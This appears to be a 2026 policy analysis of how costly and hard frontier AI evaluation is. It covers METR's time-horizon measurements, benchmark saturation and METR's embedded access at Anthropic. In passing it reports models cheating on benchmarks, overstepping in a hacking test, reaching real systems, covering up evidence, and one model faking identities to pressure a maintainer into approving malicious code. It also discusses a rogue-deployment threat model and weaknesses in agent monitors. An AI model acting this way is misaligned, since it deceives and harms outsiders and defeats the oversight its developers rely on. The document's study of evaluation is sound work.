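Suppose the regulator tolerates $10 million of damage a year, each harmful event costs $1 million, and people use the model a million times a year. The developer needs about 300,000 trials with no harmful event. If a more capable model does ten times as much damage per event and is used ten times as often, the developer needs 30 million.

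Severity matters this much only because the regulator holds the total harm fixed. A regulator could instead keep the same limit on the harm rate and require more confidence as severity rises. The number of trials would then grow only with the logarithm of the severity, as in Kaur's formula. This takes far fewer trials, but if each harm becomes ten times as severe, a model just under the limit will do ten times as much damage per use.

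Longer tasks also give a model more chances to go wrong. If one step in 100,000 is harmful, a ten-step task goes wrong about once in 10,000 attempts and a 1,000-step task about once in 100. A developer that counts each whole task as one trial doesn't need more trials to detect this harm, because each trial already contains more steps. Those steps make each trial cost more to run, so counting them again as extra trials would exaggerate how much the testing requirements grow.

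The cost of a trial includes running the model and grading the result. Evaluators also have to build each test, but only once per situation, so a fuller version of the formula is

testing effort = situations × (cost to build + trials × cost to run and grade)

Testing the best models is already expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 77 long tasks, estimates that one pass through the whole set costs between about $285 for Hunyuan hy4 and about $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra at public list prices. Astra had the highest pass rate and cost nearly $400 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost roughly a sixth as much. Running Astra 299 times on every task would cost about $9.1 million.

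Most of the spending went on tasks that the models did not solve. A model that keeps failing tends to run until it reaches its limit, so inability claims, where the developer hopes the model will fail, tend to be expensive to test.

### How METR measures task length

The best long-run evidence on how fast tasks are growing comes from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

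1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

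If *P* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time, the curve is

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

*α* reflects the model's general ability, and *β* reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate, the left side is zero, so log<sub>2</sub> *t* = *α*/*β*.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an invented slope *β* of 0.7. At 80% success, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.4, so the task length halves about twice, to about three hours. At 99%, it halves between six and seven times, to less than eight minutes. At 10%, a success rate that may matter more to an attacker who can keep trying, the task length is more than 100 hours. The 99% and 10% figures are uncertain because METR fits the whole curve with two parameters, so the top and bottom cannot vary separately.

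The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works without help. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. The people METR hires also start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

The human times are less reliable than the model results. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically has about four human attempts per task. For 29% of its 228 tasks, it has no valid human time and uses an expert's estimate.

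### When models outgrew the tasks

METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, the best models were completing most of the tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon changed only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, but the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

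The improvement lasted about three weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few tasks that the model could not solve, METR could not tell how far its ability extended. A developer that considered a 40-hour horizon dangerous could not have used this result to show that Opus 4.6 was below that threshold.

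On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. For several months, the most widely cited measure of AI progress was unreliable for the most capable models.

METR published its next update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The updated set includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier figures are consistent with this. They rose from 12 hours in February to about 40 hours for a model released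 in September, which is a doubling roughly every four months, although the two estimates come from different sets of tasks.

At a doubling every 3.6 months, the interval for Opus 4.6 covered about 13 months of progress. Forecasts have been little better. In January, Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by March she expected more than 100. The figure reported in November lies between the two. Evaluators who must commission tasks months in advance therefore cannot be sure how long the tasks need to be.

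### What 99% reliability takes

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%. In a note for METR, one of the original study's main authors explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

The figure of 300 matches the rule of three for a failure rate of 1% (3/0.01). Each trial has to be a different task because repeating the same task adds little information. METR gives an example from GPT-5, whose time horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation between runs of the same task would be about 0.67. Six runs of one task would then give only about as much information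 as 1.4 independent trials.

Faulty tasks can ruin the measurement. If 2% of the tasks are impossible, a perfect model scores 98% in every band, and its measured 99% horizon is zero. Even if only one task in 1,000 is impossible, a perfect model has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 tasks.

The opposite claim, that a model succeeds at fewer than 1% of the tasks in a band, needs the same number of tasks. Impossible tasks matter much less here. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, the evaluator has 270 usable ones, and the upper limit on the success rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%. Tasks that a model can pass by cheating are a more serious problem, since a single false success spoils a result of zero successes. METR therefore searches its runs for cheating, automatically and by hand, and several people review the cases it flags.

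A band of 300 tasks is also a very demanding target, since METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, counting all kinds and all lengths above that threshold.

### The price of longer tasks

Suppose an evaluator wants 300 tasks of 40 hours each and pays a professional $100 an hour to complete each task once. These human baselines take 12,000 hours of work and cost $1.2 million. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/3.6</sup>, or about ten, in a year. The evaluator would then need 400-hour tasks, and the baselines would cost about $12 million.

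The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, which depends on the period and the tasks that METR includes:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Cost of 300 baselines a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | 3.6 times | $4.4 million |
| 131 days (METR's trend since 2023) | 6.9 times | $8.3 million |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | 10 times | $12 million |
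| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 17 times | $21 million |

The calculation also assumes that everyone succeeds on the first attempt. With four successful baselines per task, the 40-hour set costs $4.8 million, plus the cost of failed attempts. But an evaluator who already has the 40-hour set can keep using it for shorter horizons. Adding 300 tasks at each of 20, 10 and 5 hours costs $1.05 million, less than the 40-hour band alone.

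Finding people may be harder than paying them. In a separate experiment on whether AI makes programmers faster, METR needed developers to do some work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. A baseline measures human time only if people work without AI, so an evaluator who needs someone for ten weeks will probably have to pay well over $100 an hour.

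The baselines also take a long time. One person needs ten working weeks to complete a 400-hour task. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon of the best models grows by about half in that time.

The most important assumption is that each task needs a human baseline. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. To test a claim that a model cannot carry out a particular attack, the evaluator needs a realistic version of the attack and a way to score it. The human time is useful mainly for comparing the result with other tests. But a person who completes the task also proves that it is possible and that the scoring works. Without that proof, a model's failure may be due to an impossible task or faulty scoring rather than a lack of ability.

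Estimated human completion times may be good enough for following the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours, which matters to a developer that has promised to act at 40 hours.

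Very long tasks may also be collections of shorter ones. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but teams routinely split month-long software projects into parts. In the extreme case, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Evaluators would then not need 400-hour tasks, and the baselines for the longest band would never cost more than about $2.4 million.

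Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. If it did work, it would reduce the cost of testing but would not support the safety claim. A model that had passed the 80-hour tests would also be able to do much longer projects, so the developer could no longer argue that such projects were beyond the model.

### Whether the growth is speeding up

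If each factor grows by a constant percentage a year, so does their product. Testing costs then rise exponentially, which is difficult for anyone with a fixed budget. The annual percentage increase in costs grows only if at least one factor's growth rate rises.

METR's figures suggest that growth in task length has accelerated, with a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. But the reported 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89-day figure. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the new tasks lowered the estimated task lengths for old models and raised them for recent ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Human completion times for most of the longest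 tasks are only estimates, so a consistent error in them could make growth appear to accelerate or hide a real acceleration.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always take the same gain in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in horizons since 2023 may come from this easier range, which the best models have long since passed.

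Horizons on self-contained software tasks may also overstate how fast models are improving at messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. Naam's comparison concerns extrapolations, so it is weaker evidence against METR's direct measurements. It still suggests that very long tests may become necessary later for harms that require months of messy work than for hacking, where a program can often check whether an attack succeeded.

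### Whether a few tests can stand for many

The case that testing requirements grow rapidly is weakest where one test can predict the results of others. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others too, which is why Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can combine many of them into a single scale. If the correlation were strong enough, evaluators could run a few cheap tests and infer the results of the rest. The number of situations they need to test would then grow much more slowly than the number of things a model can do.

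A cheap test can support a safety claim about a dangerous skill only if the two are extremely strongly correlated. If their correlation is *r*, predictions from the test have a typical error of √(1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>) times the skill's original spread, which is still 44% of the spread at a correlation of 0.9. Suppose models' horizons on the dangerous skill typically differ by two doublings, or a factor of four. After the cheap test, the 95% range would still extend by a factor of about 3.3 in each direction, so if the predicted horizon is 12 hours, the actual one could be anywhere from about 4 to 39 hours.

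Some of the correlation also exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. A test can perfectly separate a 2023 model from a 2026 model but be useless for comparing two models released in the same month. Developers usually need to compare models released close together, because they want to know whether a new model has crossed a threshold that the last one had not.

Time horizons can also differ greatly between fields, even when they are growing at similar rates. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. An evaluator who knew only the software horizon would need at least a few tests in each other field to estimate the ratio between the two horizons, and would have to repeat them in case the ratio changed.

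Models with high index scores can also fall short at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

Correlation between abilities probably removes the need for a good deal of testing while a model is well below the danger level. A developer can be fairly confident that a model that scores poorly in programming, chemistry and planning will not be expert at designing weapons. Near the danger level, the remaining uncertainty is too large, so the developer has to test the dangerous skill directly.

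The argument is much weaker for tendencies. Every ability benchmark rewards correct answers, so a generally better model scores higher on all of them, but no general factor is known to make a model behave well everywhere. In the study of agent teams by Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, a model's loss of safety on one task poorly predicted its loss on another.

### More consistent models

More consistent models would need fewer trials per situation. If a model always did the same thing when given the same task, one run would be enough, as it is for most conventional software. Evaluators could then spend the money they saved on more situations.

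The time horizon data show little sign of such a gain. A more consistent model should have a steeper success curve, with its 80% horizon closer to its 50% horizon. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so their ratio has stayed about the same. This is weak evidence by itself because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. But Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's method, which gives each model its own slope, with one that uses the same slope for all 26 models. The shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. If recent models had become much more consistent, a single slope should have fitted badly. There could still be a modest improvement that the slope doesn't reveal, because the slope also depends on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

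Greater consistency would not let evaluators test a model in fewer situations. If a model always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, an evaluator still needs to test it on about 300 different tasks to have a 95% chance of finding one that it fails.

Even the reduction in repeat runs looks doubtful for tests of a model's tendencies. Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in only about a fifth of the runs in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, so a single run would probably have shown no overstepping. A developer could train a model to refuse more consistently, but would need many trials to show that the training had worked.

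### Reusing evidence from earlier models

Developers release models often, and many are closely related to the previous one. If most of the evidence carried over, each new release would need only a little extra testing.

Suppose an evaluator has 2,995 clean trials of an old model, enough to rule out a harm rate of 0.1%, and counts each as half a trial of its successor. The new model then needs about 1,500 more clean trials to support the same claim. But if the tolerated rate falls to 0.01% because the new model is more dangerous or more widely used, the claim requires nearly 30,000 clean trials, and the old ones reduce that by 5%. Reusing old trials therefore reduces the testing needed by a smaller share when the requirement grows faster. The factor of a half is also a judgement, and doubt about whether the new version is worse can cancel that reduction, as it did for the updated cars that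 Zhao and colleagues studied.

Test results for one model can help predict the abilities of others in the same family. Newer models rarely lose skills, so if the old model could write a working exploit, the new one probably can too. If a developer's most capable model fails a capability test after serious elicitation, its smaller and older models would very likely fail as well, so one thorough evaluation can cover the whole family. This reduces the testing a company with several products has to do, but not the testing required for its most capable model, which takes the most effort to test.

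Even measurements of a model's abilities can go out of date when the test changes. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it made new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, and two of the five models it compared scored significantly higher with the old software. A developer that wants to compare a new model with an old one therefore has to keep the old one running and test it again.

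Tendencies don't change in one consistent direction. Training can make a model safer in one respect and less safe in another, and two versions of a model can respond differently to the test itself. In peralice's experiment, mentioning a benchmark greatly reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but not by Fable 5.1, so an evaluator who had checked only Fable 5.1 would have trusted Fable 5.2's clean results far too much.

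## What the evaluation field can supply

Developers mostly have to test a new model with existing evaluations, because a good evaluation takes longer to build than most release schedules allow. Most of the work of evaluation probably happens before the model attempts any task.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to test the claim that a model cannot complete software projects that would take an expert a full working day. The evaluator starts with a threat model, such as an agent that tampers with its developer's code, works out which skills the harm requires, and then builds tasks to test them. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that builders have to define tasks that reflect expert knowledge, score them reliably and check that the results support the claims people make from them. Apollo Research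 estimated in 2024 that a good suite can occupy a small team for months, and that running the tests may be only a tenth of the effort.

Next, people attempt the tasks. METR began its original time horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by timing experts. The professionals it hires average about five years of relevant experience. Four attempts at each of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set would take at least 992 hours, which would cost about $100,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

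METR then prepares to run the model, first connecting it to a scaffold. For an unreleased model, staff must set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the API, the interface through which outside software uses the model. For an open model, they need a hosting company that keeps no copy of the private tasks. They draw out the model's abilities on a small development set and then start six runs on each task in the main set. METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs, although six runs on all 228 of its January tasks would make 1,368.

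METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to get from setting up access to the final figure. The runs should in theory take about a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair and staff have to restart runs. Afterwards they check for cheating and make sure the model had enough tokens.

Some models cost far more to run than others. 1,000 runs would cost about $4,000 with Hunyuan hy4 and about $400,000 with GPT-6 Astra, based on their average cost per task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0.

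| Stage | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, tasks and scoring | Months for a small team | Specialists' salaries |
| Human attempts at 31 eight-hour tasks | 992 hours of expert work | About $100,000 |
| Access, elicitation, runs and checks | At least one to two weeks | $4,000 to $400,000 for 1,000 runs, plus staff |

METR does not manage to measure a time horizon for every important release. After its May 2026 update, it still had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it said it could not promise full coverage.

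### Ten days of access

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had API access to the model for ten business days. That is about enough time to run an existing test suite once, but far too little to build a new one. METR ran only a few tests, including an open-ended research task and a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it and on what it knew about earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

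METR could not have run 212 benchmarks in ten days, so Anthropic's scores let its assessment cover much more. But if Anthropic had elicited the model poorly or scored it wrongly, METR's assessment would have contained the same mistake.

METR (2026) recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November. It had tested a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. If Anthropic trained the model further between those dates, METR's results describe an older version. For both models, METR worked unpaid and drafted the summary. Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

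Building a new suite for each release would be difficult even with more time. If the length of the tasks that the best models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a team that needs six months to build a suite has to aim for tasks more than three times as long as the best models can handle when it starts.

### How tests wear out

METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the new set as nearly saturated. Saturation can weaken a safety claim even if the developer's estimate of the risk stays the same. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic still believed AI had less than doubled the speed of the company's research, but had become less confident of this because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

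Evaluators usually respond to saturation by building a harder test. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) argues that they could often fix the scoring instead. Hu re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks and found that much of the apparent saturation came from scoring each run only as a pass or a fail.

On SWE-bench Verified, the hand-checked version of the SWE-bench programming problems, the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's own tests. If the tests in a 500-problem benchmark misjudged 5% of solutions, each agent would get about 25 wrong marks, while two neighbouring agents might be only three problems apart. Correcting the errors in SWE-bench Verified does not produce a clear ranking either. When Hu corrected them, neighbours changed places no more than they did after Hu deleted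 a random sixth of each agent's passes. Passing may also mean little in practice, since METR found that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted into the real project.

A low pass mark can also hide differences between models. ALE-Bench scores solutions to programming-contest problems. These scores separate the top ten models, but all ten tie if the pass mark is the median human's result, which nearly half of the runs beat. Raising the mark would help only until models passed the new one too. Hu recommends partial credit on a fixed scale, with cost reported separately. In a re-run of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the pass mark discarded.

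Grading passes more finely would get more information out of existing tests with little extra work, and it would help evaluators follow trends. It is less useful for supporting a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill. If a model passes every task in a hacking suite, the developer can no longer use that suite to argue that the model cannot hack, no matter how it grades the passes.

Leaked answers cause a different problem, because a model may score well on a test without having the skill. OpenAI avoided this by also testing Astra on newly disclosed browser flaws, but it used only 20 of them. A model that failed on all 20 could still plausibly succeed on up to about 14% of such flaws. The set will also go out of date, because security researchers publish explanations of flaws after developers fix them, and later models may train on those explanations.

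Keeping the tasks secret slows this down but does not stop a developer from training on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's time horizon set has few tasks in each range of lengths and that the topics are public. A developer could therefore raise its model's score by training it on a few kinds of work, without seeing the tasks themselves.

### Containing the model during a test

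Anyone who tests a capable agent now also has to stop it from doing damage. In 2026, models from several developers reached real systems during tests. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony in September about one incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and about similar patterns across the industry. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

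A contained test needs an isolated network, imitations of the outside services the agent would normally use, a reliable way to shut everything down, and logs that the agent cannot change. METR argued in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore protect the software that records agents' actions as carefully as their most critical security systems.

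Set-up mistakes are hard to avoid in a large programme. If an evaluator builds 200 test environments separately and each has a 1% chance of being left open to the internet by a faulty network setting, there is an 87% chance that at least one is open. Using the same infrastructure for all of them leaves fewer places for a mistake, but then a single mistake exposes every test. Either way, the evaluator has to test the containment before testing the model, and check the logs afterwards.

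Containment can also make the results less valid. An agent that meets imitation websites and colleagues may realise it is being tested. METR is considering highly realistic simulations for its tests of what models tend to do, but it does not know whether they are feasible. Some evaluators will probably have to choose between a safe test that the model can recognise and a realistic one that could harm outsiders.

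### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing themselves because they get each model first, have the computing power, and are the only ones who can see how people use their products. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office also test or supervise models. Non-profits, including METR and the research lab Transluce, evaluate models too, as do companies such as Accenture, which works for Anthropic.

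These organisations partly depend on the same few specialists. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is also a partner of the UK institute, belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Counting the organisations therefore exaggerates how much independent expertise exists.

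METR has about 35 employees. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is a lot for a group of its size, but testing can use it up quickly. One human attempt at each of 300 tasks that take 400 hours would cost about $12 million. METR could pay that, but it would also need to find about 60 experts willing to work without AI for a year.

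The same page lists eight assessments of particular companies or models between March and early November 2026, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered more companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for that report. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without any human knowing.

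Two of the eight assessments show how much a small team can find. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had done the same at OpenAI in three weeks, with similar results. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Both exercises were searches for faults, which a few skilled people with access can do quickly, but showing that no serious fault remains would take far more work.

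### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can redact information in categories it defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

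METR had by then spent two months on its largest assessment of the company, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

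METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster research leaves less time to evaluate each model. It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's composite benchmark score gave an estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

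Even with this access, half a year of one person's work on one question at one company left the answer uncertain by more than a factor of two. METR also learned things that outsiders could not have known. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate only just below two and described it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97.

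Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion from it.

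Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, and that question remains open.

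### Too small and too close

The sharpest criticism came before the assessment was finished. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no power over it. Only some of METR's roughly 35 employees evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

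Gyges also disputes METR's financial independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. Free tokens are a weaker tie than equity, but they save METR a lot of money, since 1,000 runs of an expensive model cost $400,000.

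METR has disclosed some of these problems itself. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also warned that it could lose access if it criticised redactions. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. This statement counters the charge that METR oversells itself, but it also supports Gyges's main point, because a company cannot rely on METR as an auditor if METR does not consider itself one.

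METR's record so far does not suggest that it is simply lenient. It said Anthropic's argument was far from adequate to rule out misalignment, and it used evidence from its inside access to dispute whether the company had crossed a warning threshold. METR's lack of authority is the more serious weakness. Anthropic can decline requests, redact evidence or end the arrangement, and METR can respond only by saying so publicly.

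Working inside a company may also affect evaluators' judgement and how the models behave. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the law professor Lilian Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The article also describes an experiment where Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. An evaluator with a company account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

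### Whether AI can enlarge the supply

AI already does much of the repetitive work of running and grading tests. METR uses language models to flag runs where a model may have cheated, and has improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. When it assessed Anthropic, METR used most of its free tokens to analyse data. Anthropic could not have searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins without automated reading.

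The gain from this is limited if running the tests is only a tenth of the work. Eliminating that tenth would let the same people carry out only 11% more evaluations. If AI also halved the work of designing and building the tests, they could carry out 2.2 times as many evaluations as they do now. The case for a much larger supply therefore depends mostly on whether AI can design good tests.

For the capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026, METR had models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not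 surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

This result is discouraging, but it does not show that AI is useless for design. If METR's researchers had scored 20 designs, finding none useful would be compatible with a success rate of almost 14%. Even a 5% success rate could be worthwhile. If an expert needs two hours to judge each design, finding one good idea in 20 would take 40 hours, much less than the months a team can spend on a suite. The expert's time would become the bottleneck, and someone would still have to build the test.

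Models may also be more helpful once a person has decided what to measure. People can check the code a model writes for a test environment, or the harder variants of a task it produces. Deciding which task would reveal a danger takes the kind of judgement that METR found models are weaker at.

Automated graders carry their own risks, especially if they come from the same family as the model under test and share its blind spots. METR had a model monitor agents for a hidden second task and found that detection depended on the monitor's capability relative to the agent's. An evaluator testing the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to use as the monitor. People therefore have to prepare positive controls to check the monitor regularly.

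### Proposals and their obstacles

Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The company compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank examiners work for a government with the power to punish, while METR stays at Anthropic's invitation. A law could remove that difference by giving evaluators a right of access and letting a regulator decide disputes over redactions. For now there is mainly the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

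Even with legal powers, auditors would have no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She adds that evaluators need to test the complete agent, since better surrounding software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing complete agents is expensive, and the methods are still developing.

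Wider access would help outsiders check each other's work, and reproducing a result may require the model's weights. But each organisation that holds sensitive material gives thieves another target. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models, and in a separate incident METR's public systems were systematically probed. METR believes nothing sensitive was reached in either incident. An evaluator that held the weights of an unreleased model would attract more determined attackers, so it would have to spend part of its budget on security.

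Evaluators could also share more of what they build. Ghosh and colleagues argue that open tasks and tools let new teams concentrate on expertise and validation instead of starting from nothing, and let others scrutinise the methods. But published tasks leak into training data, so it would be sensible to publish the software that runs and scores tests, along with some sample tasks, and keep the real tasks private. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people to get in touch if they wanted to help government or other auditors carry out evaluations that METR designs, which would spread scarce design skills further.

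Finding enough people may be the hardest part. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. He also says auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. AI companies want to hire most of the people who could do this work, as the job offer to METR's assessor illustrates.

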